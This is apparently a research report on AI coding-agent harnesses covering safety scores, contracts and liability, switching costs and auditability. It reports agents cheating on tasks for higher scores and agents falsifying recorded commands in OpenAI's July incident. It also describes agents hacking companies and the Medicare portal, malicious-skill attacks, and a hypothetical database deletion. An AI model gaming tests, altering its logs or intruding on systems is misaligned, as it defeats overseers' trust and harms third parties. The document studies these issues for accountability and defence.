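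Gray Swan's scores can't show whether vendor harnesses are safer unless it ran the same model in both a vendor harness and an independent one. If it ran every model in the same harness, the scores allow a fair comparison of the models but may not predict how they behave in Claude Code or Codex. If it ran each model in its vendor's harness, the scores apply to products that people use, but readers can't tell how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the harness.

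*BAITBENCH* (2026) compared how often models cheated in their native harnesses and in OpenCode. It gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that would raise their scores dishonestly. GPT-5.4 cheated in 51% of runs in its native harness and 58% in OpenCode, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 71% and 67%, respectively. With roughly 100 matched comparisons for each model, neither difference was statistically significant.

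Harness effects of that size couldn't explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs, but they could change the order of models only a few points apart. Larger reversals are possible for other harms. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes.

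Evaluators could solve much of this problem by publishing the harness, its version and its permission settings with each score. The US standards agency NIST suggests that evaluators share the configurations they used, even when they can't share transcripts. According to *Mingbird* (2026), other researchers have called for mandatory disclosure of the harness.

### How updates change an agent

Even a score that names the harness can soon be out of date. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested releases of Qwen Code, the harness Alibaba makes alongside its Qwen models, with one fixed model. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, and one of the earliest releases had the best result. Some of this variation was chance, since two runs of the same release gave different results on about 12% of tasks.

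One update shows how hard such changes are for users to trace. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens per task, but still fixed 26% of bugs. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results reached the model. The update passed all the project's automated checks, none of which measured token use. Most coding agents update automatically or press users to upgrade, so a customer could see the bill rise and reasonably blame the model.

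Users have made similar complaints about other vendors' harnesses. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite a user's report in Codex's public issue tracker that a harness change had sharply reduced quality, and complaints about rising token use in Claude Code. The researchers didn't test these claims. They couldn't have run the same experiment on Claude Code's history, because their method required open source code.

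The study measured bug fixing and cost, not safety. But the same kinds of changes could affect safety, because an update can rewrite an agent's instructions or change how it presents untrusted text to the model. Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week during the study period. At that rate, it would have had more than 200 releases between Zhang and colleagues' test of a July version and early December.

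### Why raw counts of flaws mislead

Researchers have reported serious weaknesses in both kinds of harness. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested attacks on OpenClaw through skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. Malicious skills that contained a program worked at least 77% of the time with every model tested, while those that contained only written instructions worked 3.3% of the time with Claude Opus. A careful model can reject bad instructions, but it may never examine what a program does, so the harness has to restrict the program.

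Claude Code and Codex also have safety problems. Feng and colleagues based their risk categories partly on problems that users had reported in both. According to Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier research, other teams have attacked both harnesses through memory files and malicious skills.

Counting such reports wouldn't show which harness is safest. OpenClaw was a target in at least five of the 2026 studies discussed here, so its record partly reflects how much attention it gets. A popular harness has more people looking for flaws, and public code makes flaws easier to find. A project that publishes every flaw can look worse than one that fixes them quietly. A count also gives a minor display bug the same weight as a flaw that lets a stranger run commands.

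General bug reports illustrate the problem. In the year that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied, users filed 8,621 issues about OpenCode, 5,574 about Codex and 200 about OpenHands CLI. But OpenCode had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, while OpenHands CLI had 110. VS Code, Microsoft's mature code editor, had the most issues, with more than 40,000. Most of these issues are probably unrelated to security.

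Repair times can also be misleading. OpenCode's median time to resolve an issue was 0.82 days, compared with 10.84 days for Google's Gemini CLI. But OpenCode had closed only 54% of its issues, while Gemini CLI had closed 82%. OpenCode may have fixed easy issues quickly and left the hard ones open. A useful security comparison would follow flaws of similar severity from the first private report until most users had installed the fix.

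### Vendor resources and outside review

Vendors have advantages because they can pay security staff, study attacks across many customers and train a model to work with their own harness. OpenAI has preliminary evidence that its production setup sharply reduced attacks on outside systems. This suggests that such work can help, although the test didn't include an independent harness.

Those advantages don't reliably produce a safer agent. In Feng and colleagues' test, Codex did worse than three independent harnesses, even with OpenAI's own models. Vendors' own agents have also misbehaved, as in OpenAI's July incident. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

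Vendors aren't clearly faster either. OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week, more than Codex or Gemini CLI. Those two had closed a larger share of their issues, which fits the argument that vendors have more staff. But Alibaba's Qwen Code had closed only 57%, about the same as OpenCode.

Open code lets outsiders find problems and suggest fixes, whether or not the harness comes from a vendor, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Good safety design doesn't require owning the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who used an automated search to find safer ways of organizing several agents and reported a 79.4% improvement in safety.

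The strongest practical argument for an independent harness is that users can set limits that suit their work. A company could add a package check like the one Bagmar and Saraf built, or run the agent in a container that holds no passwords. Claude Code and Codex users can add many of the same protections, but they start with some safeguards on. A Pi user who adds nothing relies largely on the model to avoid harmful actions. In Feng and colleagues' test, Opus 4.8 in Pi still caused harm in 28% of the risky tasks.

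## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm?

Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts, the customer bears most of the loss when an agent causes harm, even if only the vendor could inspect or change the safeguard that failed. How the customer pays determines which contract applies and how much the vendor can owe. Courts and legislatures can override parts of these contracts, but the EU's new law on defective software protects private individuals, not businesses.

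### What the contracts provide

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual Claude plans such as Pro and Max, while its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover API keys and the Team and Enterprise plans. A programmer who switches Claude Code from a Max login to an API key therefore comes under a different contract while using the same harness.

The consumer terms make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. Under the commercial terms, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and has to decide when a person should review the output.

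OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) likewise make individuals responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. Businesses and API customers sign a separate Services Agreement, whose current version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. On September 30, the day after launching its always-on Dots agents, OpenAI added a clause about agents to its *Service terms* (2026), which supplement both contracts. The clause makes users responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do for them, and requires them to supervise the agents as closely as the possible consequences warrant.

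The table compares the most each vendor can owe and who must indemnify whom (cover the other side's damages and legal costs if a third party sues). The row on OpenAI's business agreement is based on the May 2025 text.

| Contract | Most the vendor can owe | Who indemnifies whom |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals in the US | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user covers Anthropic for claims arising from the user's use |
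| Anthropic, API, Team and Enterprise | 12 months' fees, apart from indemnities | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims. The customer covers claims about its inputs, its data and prohibited uses. |
| OpenAI, individual plans | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Only businesses and organizations have to cover OpenAI |
| OpenAI, API and business plans | 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims. The customer covers claims about its applications, its content and breaches of the agreement. |

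Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's indemnity covers a deleted database or a leaked password. Their protection against intellectual property claims can also narrow when a customer uses another company's harness. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its service with outside technology. OpenAI's customers lose their cover for output if they combined the output with other companies' products or turned off relevant safety features.

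Because the caps depend on fees, customers on a cheap subscription can also recover less. Usage like Willison's costs $100 a month on his plan or about $1,200 a month through the API. After a year, the cap would be $600 on the subscription and about $14,400 on an API key. The higher cap may not help much, since the commercial terms exclude lost data and lost profits.

European consumers get better terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland preserve their statutory rights and don't require a general indemnity from them. But these terms forbid business use and exclude liability for business losses, so they offer little protection to a freelancer who uses a Pro plan for client work.

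An AI agent isn't necessarily a legal agent, meaning someone who acts for another person and owes them duties. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI vendors' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's business agreement under which OpenAI and the customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors." A customer arguing that OpenAI owed them an agent's duty of loyalty would have to overcome that clause.

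### A deleted database under four arrangements

Suppose a three-person software studio maintains a hotel's booking system. One of its programmers asks an agent to remove old test bookings. The agent finds the password for the live database in a settings file and uses it to delete everything there. The newest backup is a week old, and the hotel loses $40,000. The hotel would almost certainly sue the studio first, because the two have a contract and the studio chose to use an agent. The studio would then try to recover some of the money from whoever supplied the agent.

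If the studio uses Claude Code on a $100 Max plan, Anthropic's classifier could block the command. The programmer could also prevent the deletion by keeping the live password out of the project or using the sandbox to limit network access. The programmer's machine has a transcript of the conversation, but Anthropic may delete its own copy after 30 days, before a lawsuit begins. Under the consumer terms, the studio could recover at most $600 from Anthropic, or 1.5% of the loss. The hotel never agreed to those terms, so it could sue Anthropic for more. Anthropic could then use the indemnity to demand that the studio cover its damages and legal fees.

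OpenCode with an Anthropic API key has no Anthropic classifier. Under OpenCode's current defaults, the programmer probably approved the deletion or had written a rule that allowed it. OpenCode's developers could have built in a stricter check for database commands, while Anthropic could only have trained the model to be more careful. The studio has the only record of the permission prompt, which may show that its own programmer approved the deletion. OpenCode's open-source license disclaims liability, so suing its developers would be difficult. If the studio spends $200 a month on tokens, Anthropic's liability is capped at $2,400, but the exclusion for lost data could reduce the payment to nothing. The studio's duty to indemnify Anthropic is narrower than on the Max plan.

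The evidence is more scattered when a partner app draws on the studio's ChatGPT plan. The partner designs the permission checks and has the record of tool calls. OpenAI has the model's inputs and replies, and the studio may have only what the app displays. Either the partner or the studio could have limited database access, while OpenAI could have trained a more careful model or refused to admit the partner. OpenAI's service terms say that the partner's own terms govern the information users share with it, so the studio would have to look there for compensation. If the partner also caps its liability at the fees it received, the studio might get almost nothing, because it pays OpenAI for the tokens and may pay the partner little or nothing.

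An employee might connect such an app before the studio's owners have read its contract. OpenAI turns on the ChatGPT login by default for organizations that haven't set a policy, but using a plan's allowance requires a separate approval.

Anthropic has a different arrangement for platforms that run Claude Code for their own customers. As of August, it required each person to sign in with their own credentials and pay under their own agreement, and it didn't let the platform modify the program. A platform that found a faulty permission check could tighten the container that Claude Code ran in but couldn't repair the check.

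With Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts, the studio could still have required approval for shell commands, limited network access or withheld the live password. Anthropic could have set stricter defaults, and it has the fullest record, which the studio can download. But the service is in beta, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* exclude indemnity for beta services and limit the company's liability to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. A studio that spends $200 a month could recover at most $1,000, compared with $2,400 under the ordinary commercial cap.

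OpenAI's Agents API is also in beta, and ConductAtlas found a clause in OpenAI's business terms that excludes all liability for beta services. The vendors therefore promise less for these products than for those over which they have less control.

The company hosting the database could be drawn into any of these disputes, because it could have delayed the deletion or kept a recoverable copy. Hosting companies have begun to prepare for such disputes. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms* announced changes to clarify "shared responsibility" when an AI tool, including a third-party tool the customer connected, acts on a customer's account.

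### What European law changes

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, makers can't use these contracts to avoid liability to some victims. Member states have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the maker was careless.

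The hotel couldn't use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted someone's family photos, that person could claim for the loss, though probably not if they could restore the photos from a backup for free.

Who counts as the maker depends on the harness. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model inside it. An independent harness is made by its own developer, but the model vendor could also be liable if the model is a defective component that the developer integrated or approved. The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption should protect a volunteer project, but a company that gives away a harness to sell a paid service might not qualify.

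The directive also helps claimants who don't have the logs. If their case is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the maker doesn't comply. The maker also stays responsible for defects it introduces in later updates, which matters for harnesses that change several times a week.

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong and doesn't give victims a right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The AI Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer that uses the system at work. For Claude Code, Anthropic is both kinds of provider and the studio is the deployer. For OpenCode, the harness's developers would be the system provider, though many open-source systems are exempt. A studio that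 sold an agent under its own name could become a system provider too.

The Act's duties for model providers have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The logging duties cover only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must build in automatic logging, and providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delays the logging duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't have required anyone to keep a log of the hotel's deletion.

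### American statutes and rulings

California law governs Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's consumer terms for American customers. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. So neither the studio nor Anthropic could defend against a claim by arguing that the agent acted on its own. They could still blame each other, because the statute leaves causation and comparative fault to the courts. California also doesn't enforce liability caps against claims of fraud or willful injury, but caps between businesses usually hold for ordinary carelessness.

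A few court rulings point toward wider liability for AI companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go forward after a teenager's suicide. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California accepted that a company whose software screens job applicants could be liable under discrimination law as an agent of the employers that use the software. So under at least some statutes, a vendor may be an agent in the legal sense because of the work it does, regardless of its contract.

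Both were early rulings about whether a case could continue, and neither involved a coding agent. The hotel's claim could also fail because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

### The Medicare breach

Customer contracts don't settle who is responsible when a vendor's own agent enters a third party's system. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website for data on Australia's public health insurance, and reached public and non-public files. The Australian government had no say in the agent's harness, permissions or sandbox, and could only try to prevent the breach through the portal's own security.

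OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He complained to Altman directly and described the attack in a speech to the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised. Information Age reported in November that Albanese called the direct effects minor. The government may have caused some of the delay, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) drew on emails and texts that revealed "delays and worries in Canberra."

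In the hotel example, the studio could open a transcript the same afternoon. Australian officials could examine the portal's records, but they needed OpenAI to explain what the agent had been doing and where else it had gone. A victim that learns of an intrusion months later may also no longer have its own server logs.

OpenAI couldn't pass responsibility to a customer here because no subscriber was directing the agent. The Australian government had no contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI's liability caps wouldn't bind it, but it also had no agreed deadline for a warning. Privacy laws often require organizations to report breaches of personal data they hold, but that doesn't help if the organization hasn't noticed the breach.

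The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. A similar breach in Europe might not count as serious if its effects were minor, and this duty does not include telling the victim. Requiring vendors to promptly notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission would address the problem more directly.

### Responsibility without control

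There are good reasons to make customers responsible for some harm. Anthropic can't know which of a studio's databases matters most or whether it has a backup, and a studio that expected full compensation might be less careful with its passwords. In its clause on agents, OpenAI asks users to give clear instructions and set limits, which fits this reasoning because users can do both.

The argument is weaker for a safeguard inside the vendor's software. A Claude Code user can add rules to the classifier but can't retrain it or fix the part that runs on Anthropic's servers. Under the consumer terms, Anthropic can also update its software without advance notice. If an update made the classifier miss a dangerous command it used to block, the user would still be responsible for the action.

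American negligence law has a simple test that shows why responsibility could be shared. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost is lower than the expected harm it would prevent:

*B* < *pL*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each month of causing a $40,000 loss like the hotel's. The expected loss is $40 a month, so the studio should pay $5 a month for a nightly backup that would prevent most of it. If the vendor has 100,000 customers with the same risk and no such backups, their combined expected loss is $4 million a month. A $1 million improvement to the classifier that halved the risk would pay for itself in about two weeks.

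These figures are invented, and backups would reduce the losses that the vendor's improvement could prevent. Both precautions can still be worth their cost, but the contracts leave nearly all of the loss with the studio. Vendors have other reasons to improve their safeguards, such as keeping customers and avoiding bad publicity. But when compensation to the studio is capped at $600, the prospect of paying it gives Anthropic very little reason to spend that $1 million.

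An independent harness lets the studio read the code and change the permission checks, but it doesn't add anyone to share the loss with. A larger company could negotiate a higher liability cap or a broader indemnity. A small customer can protect itself more dependably by keeping live passwords away from the agent and storing backups where it can't reach them.

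## What makes it hard to leave a vendor's harness?

A customer who dislikes a vendor's safeguards or contract can switch to another harness and can now take much of their setup with them. For heavy subscribers who want to keep using Claude, the biggest obstacle is losing the flat price, which most likely doesn't cover independent harnesses. For companies that pay by the token, the main obstacle is having to rebuild permission rules and sandbox settings, because import tools convert only some of them. Leading models seem to perform almost as well in another developer's harness.

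### What a team builds up over time

Teams gradually write instruction files for the harness. In Claude Code, the main one is CLAUDE.md, which contains project instructions that the program reads at the start of every session. Teams can also write skills for particular jobs. According to *Cortex* (2026), Claude Code keeps only a short description of each skill in the model's context and loads the rest when the model or the user opens the skill.

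Many teams also set up hooks, such as a code checker that runs after every file edit. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) points out that hooks don't rely on the model deciding to act. This makes them useful as safeguards as well as conveniences.

Stored memory and transcripts are a weaker reason to stay. Claude Code keeps transcripts for only 30 days by default, so a team that leaves has little history to lose. Sessions in a hosted runtime are harder to move because the vendor stores them.

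Staff habits can make a harness hard to leave, though their effect is difficult to measure. People learn its commands and get a sense of when to trust it. The developer who writes Invidious Musings moved to OpenCode and replaced Claude Sonnet with the open models Qwen and GLM, so habits don't keep everyone from leaving. But this developer preferred OpenCode's interface, and employees who have to switch because their employer did may find it harder.

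### Do models need their own vendor's harness?

Training can also fit a model to a particular harness. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that developers reportedly optimize some models, including Claude, for particular harnesses. If a model performed much worse in other harnesses, a customer would have to accept lower quality to leave the vendor's.

Small open models can develop this kind of dependence. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on agent tasks, either in one harness or in three, then tested it in all three. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model passed.

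| Harnesses used in training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points in that harness but less than 5 in the other two. Training in all three added 20 points in Codex. *Harness-S* (2026) found a similar pattern with a smaller Qwen model, which kept its advantage over other training methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw but scored lower in both than in the harness it was trained in.

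Liu and Han cite a larger effect from Thangarajah's *DCAS* (2026), in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another. The original models varied far less between harnesses. *DCAS* argues that the fine-tuned models had learned one harness's way of planning. Most open training data of this kind comes from a single harness, OpenHands. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples with better planning improved results in other harnesses too, so developers can reduce the dependence. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent it by training a model in many small harnesses with interchangeable parts.

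Commercial models seem to depend much less on their vendor's harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared vendor harnesses with deepagents, an independent harness, on 80 private coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of them in Anthropic's Agent SDK and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in Codex and 54.4% in deepagents. The margins of error are wide enough that vendor harnesses could still have an advantage of about 7 points.

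Opus did 9 points worse in Anthropic's harness on tasks from real code repositories and 24 points better on programming-contest problems. However, Arjmandi chose to split the tasks this way after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems. Deepagents cost about 1.2 times as much per solved task with GPT-5.5. It also appeared more expensive with Opus, but missing usage records make that result uncertain.

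On a larger set of 391 bug fixes, Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's true lead was probably between 0 and 4 percentage points. They also tested the older Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks after removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, and separately after removing its shell. Each time, the model came within one task of its usual score, so it evidently didn't need the exact tools Anthropic supplies.

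*AppSci-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found that Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were all better at building AI agents in their vendors' harnesses than in the benchmark's own. Part of the lead may come from extra work, since Claude Code used about 1.5 times as many tokens as the benchmark's harness with Opus 5 and three times as many with Opus 4.8. In the condition where Opus 5 used about the same number of tokens in both harnesses, it scored higher in the benchmark's. A team that keeps Claude but leaves Claude Code should therefore expect little change on bug fixes, and perhaps a larger loss on long, open-ended projects.

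### What already carries over

Shared formats have made much of a team's setup portable. Barbaste and colleagues found that nine of the eleven harnesses they studied supported skills in the SKILL.md format, and eight supported the Model Context Protocol. A team can connect the same bug tracker or database to any harness that supports the protocol, though each harness needs its own login details and approval rules.

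Some harnesses also read or copy each other's formats. OpenCode reads Claude Code's skills folder without changes, OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugins, and Codex uses the same hook names. Codex reads project instructions from a plain text file called AGENTS.md. Recent versions of Claude Code also read that file if the project has no CLAUDE.md, so a team that keeps its instructions in AGENTS.md can use either harness without converting them.

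In June 2026, OpenAI added a command to Codex that imports settings, skills and chat history from Claude Code. According to *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (2026), a July update extended it to Cursor users and to project memories. Hermes, an independent harness, has an importer for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents. Nous Research's *Import from Other Agents* explains that the importer previews every change and can later pull in updates from the old harness, so people can use both harnesses during a trial.

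### A team of ten leaves Claude Code

Suppose ten programmers share a CLAUDE.md file, a dozen skills, three outside tools and four hooks. Their rules let the agent run tests without asking but forbid it from reading `.env` files, which hold passwords. They also turn on the sandbox and limit it to a few network addresses.

The table shows what the Codex and Hermes importers would do with this setup. It draws on OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex*, Nous Research's guide, and *I tried importing Claude Code's settings and chat history using /import* (Nishimura, 2026). Nishimura tried importing chat history and read Codex's code to see how it handled the rest.

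| Part of the setup | Importing to Codex | Importing to Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Project or global instructions | Converts to AGENTS.md | Saves global instructions as memory entries |
| Skills | Copies them | Copies them |
| Outside tools | Copies the settings, but custom logins need checking | Copies the settings without passwords |
| Hooks | Converts the common kind and skips unsupported ones | No conversion listed |
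| Permission rules | Mostly not converted, as of June | Converts rules that allow or deny shell commands, and reports the others |
| Sandbox | Mainly whether it is on, as of June | No conversion listed |
| Chat sessions | Up to 50 from the past 30 days | No conversion listed |

The team would still have to edit some of what it imports. Codex's importer replaces mentions of Claude with its own terms, but Nishimura warns that it leaves the names of tools specific to Claude Code in the instructions.

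The more serious problem is that some safeguards don't carry over. June's version of the importer wouldn't have transferred the rule against reading `.env` files. The team could restore it with one line in a Codex permission profile, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes, but someone has to know that it is missing. Hermes doesn't convert the rule either, because the rule applies to a tool specific to Claude Code, but Hermes lists it as unconverted.

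Permission rules and sandboxes also depend on each other. Anthropic offers a mode in which shell commands run without approval as long as they stay in the sandbox. A team might reasonably let the agent run tests without approval because the sandbox blocks unfamiliar sites. Hermes would import the rule that allows the tests but not the sandbox that made the rule safe. Unless the team isolates Hermes some other way, a malicious package could then send files to an attacker during a test.

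Copying the rules by hand can go wrong too. Claude Code checks deny rules first, wherever they appear in the list. According to Apache Magpie's *permission-audit*, OpenCode applies the last matching rule. Suppose the team's list denies `git push`, which publishes code, and then allows all `git` commands. Claude Code would block the push, but OpenCode would allow it if someone copied the rules in the same order. By default, OpenCode also lets the agent reach files outside the project without a prompt. Even teams that stay with OpenCode may have to rewrite their rules, because version 2 doesn't accept version 1's format.

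A rule written for one harness often has no direct equivalent in another. Codex has one setting for what the agent can touch and another for when it must ask, while Claude Code's permission rules cover both, according to course slides from UT Austin. A team can avoid some of the work of translating rules by keeping its checks in a separate script, as the open-source project Apache Magpie does with its rules for dangerous commands. Claude Code and Codex both send shell commands to that script, which can block them before they run.

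If a team of ten programmers spent 40 hours converting and testing its setup, and each programmer spent another four hours learning the new harness, the move would cost $8,000 at $100 an hour. These figures are assumptions, but they are small next to the price gap. If all ten were on $100 plans and used as much Claude as Willison, switching to API keys would cost an extra $11,000 every month. They could avoid that by using a ChatGPT plan in Codex or OpenCode, but they would have to change models.

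A company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan already pays API prices, so the $8,000 would be its main cost, and it might be tempted to save money by testing less. A missing instruction soon causes the agent to do something visibly wrong, but a missing deny rule may go unnoticed until the agent does what the rule used to forbid.

### A common record of harness settings

Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record that would make such losses easier to spot. The record describes settings from different harnesses in the same terms so that people can compare them. It doesn't convert settings from one harness to another, despite the word "portable" in the paper's title.

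For each release, the record must name the harness, its version and the model it runs. It then describes the eight parts of the harness and lists what users or agents may change. For each run, it must also include:

- the settings in force at the start
- every important change during the run, with who requested it, who authorized it and whether anyone reversed it
- the settings and outcome at the end

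The permissions entry has to show which rules take precedence. If the team of ten filled in one record for Claude Code and another for OpenCode, they would see the difference in rule order before anyone ran an agent.

Gertler and colleagues haven't tested the record in an experiment. They filled in one example for Claude Code, using public documentation, and another for an imaginary research agent. They call the record's use outside coding a hypothesis. Claude Code doesn't produce any of the three records for individual runs, although its logs would allow a partial reconstruction of the changes. Vendors may resist publishing the details because doing so would reveal design choices. Gertler and colleagues suggest large buyers could require the record in their contracts.

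A record is only as reliable as the software that writes it. An agent that can turn off an approval rule might be able to leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI's July incident, which found that about 7% of the transcripts examined had small sections where agents had made the recorded commands differ from the real ones. They therefore want the record stored where the agent can't write to it and checked against independent observations.

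### When a vendor's harness runs other companies' models

Customers can also leave the vendor's model and keep its harness. In June 2026, developers noticed that Codex could run open models. 新智元's *OpenAI“最开放”一次，Codex不再独宠GPT* (2026), a Chinese technology report, explains that one command-line option connects Codex to models on the user's computer, and that users can add other suppliers in a settings file. Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, encouraged this by reminding users that its app, command-line program and development kit all worked with open models.

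Codex sends requests in the format of OpenAI's Responses API, but DeepSeek and most other open models used an older format, so developers put a translation program between Codex and those models. Some developers wanted GPT to plan the work and a cheaper model to carry it out.

Claude Code can run rival models in a similar way. In July, the developer Theo observed that GPT-5.6 Sol did better on some tasks in Claude Code than in Codex. *AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷* (冬梅, 2026) reports that Sottiaux then posted instructions for running the model in Claude Code and promised to reset users' limits if Anthropic blocked the method.

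In August, Anthropic suspended the account of Alex Getman, a developer who had tried the combination, citing "suspicious signals". Cherny replied that Anthropic doesn't ban people for using other models in Claude Code and supports their doing so through translation programs. He said an unrelated account check was almost certainly responsible, and the company restored the account. Sottiaux reset the limits anyway and said people should be free to choose their harness. By September, The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reported that developers were using other models in Claude Code to save money.

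This makes users less dependent on the model but can make them more dependent on the harness. Getman's version kept Claude Code's interface, tools, skills and permission system, and changed only the model. The team of ten could do the same and avoid the $8,000 move, but they would then keep adding skills and rules in Claude Code's format. Anthropic would lose the revenue from their tokens, but it would still design their permission checks and could more easily win them back to Claude later. 新智元 suspects that OpenAI similarly wants to let people change models in Codex as long as they keep using the tool.

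The safeguards would also come from different companies. The team would keep Claude Code's sandbox and deny rules, but the new model's developer would decide what it was trained to refuse. If the model ran on the team's own computers, no vendor would monitor the requests for misuse. The combination may be less safe than either vendor's model in that vendor's own harness. Zhang and colleagues found this when they tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code.

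Newer programs might also make a harness easier to leave. Barbaste and colleagues describe Omnigent, a Databricks program that runs eleven vendors' harnesses through one interface. OpenHands can also pass work to Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. A team using such a program could change harnesses without learning a new interface, but it would still need to check each one's permission rules and sandbox.

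## How many harnesses can outsiders inspect?

Outsiders can read the source code of most coding harnesses, but not of Claude Code, the one developers use most. In July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues listed 26 coding harnesses, including Claude Code, and 18 had public source code. An independent audit also requires testing the harness, and vendors' pricing can make an independent harness more expensive to test than the vendor's own.

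### What an audit needs

An auditor who wants to know how a harness behaves, and why, needs five things:

- source code that people can read
- a version that stays the same while the tests run
- full transcript logs, including tool calls and their results
- permission to test the program, including by attacking it
- model access at an affordable price

| Harness | Readable source | Fixed version | Full logs | Permission to test the program | Flat-price model access |
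|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Partly | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Codex | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Enterprise licenses only |
| OpenCode, Pi and OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With GPT, but probably not with Claude |
| Claude Managed Agents, hosted | No | No | Yes | Limited | No |

An auditor can keep using one release of Claude Code, but Anthropic can still change the parts that run on its servers. Similarly, Codex downloads instructions for each model from OpenAI, which can revise them without releasing a new version of the program.

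An open-source license lets anyone modify and attack a harness on their own machine, but the model vendor's terms still apply to the model. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms forbid reverse engineering. They also bar automated access without an API key unless Anthropic has explicitly allowed it, as it has for subscribers' own scripts using `claude -p`. The terms don't make clear whether a subscriber could run thousands of simulated attacks through `claude -p`.

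Account checks can also interrupt a test, as Alex Getman's suspension in August suggests. He used a forwarding program that, according to 冬梅, runs on the user's machine and leaves Claude Code unmodified. An auditor could use the same setup to record everything Claude Code sends to the model, including its instructions and tool definitions. The recording would not include the code that enforces Claude Code's permissions.

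### Reading the code of eleven harnesses

Barbaste and colleagues compared how a fixed version of each harness handled the agent loop, tools, memory, safety and other functions. They had also kept April copies of eight of the harnesses, so they could see what changed over three months.

The paper describes seven of the eleven harnesses as open source and the other four as vendors' products. But three of those four, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe, also have public code. For Claude Code, the researchers used a copy of the source that circulated after it was accidentally exposed in March. By July, Anthropic was shipping a considerably different version, and the researchers call their Claude Code analysis their least reproducible. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold*, a similar study of thirteen harnesses, left Claude Code out because Anthropic hadn't published its source.

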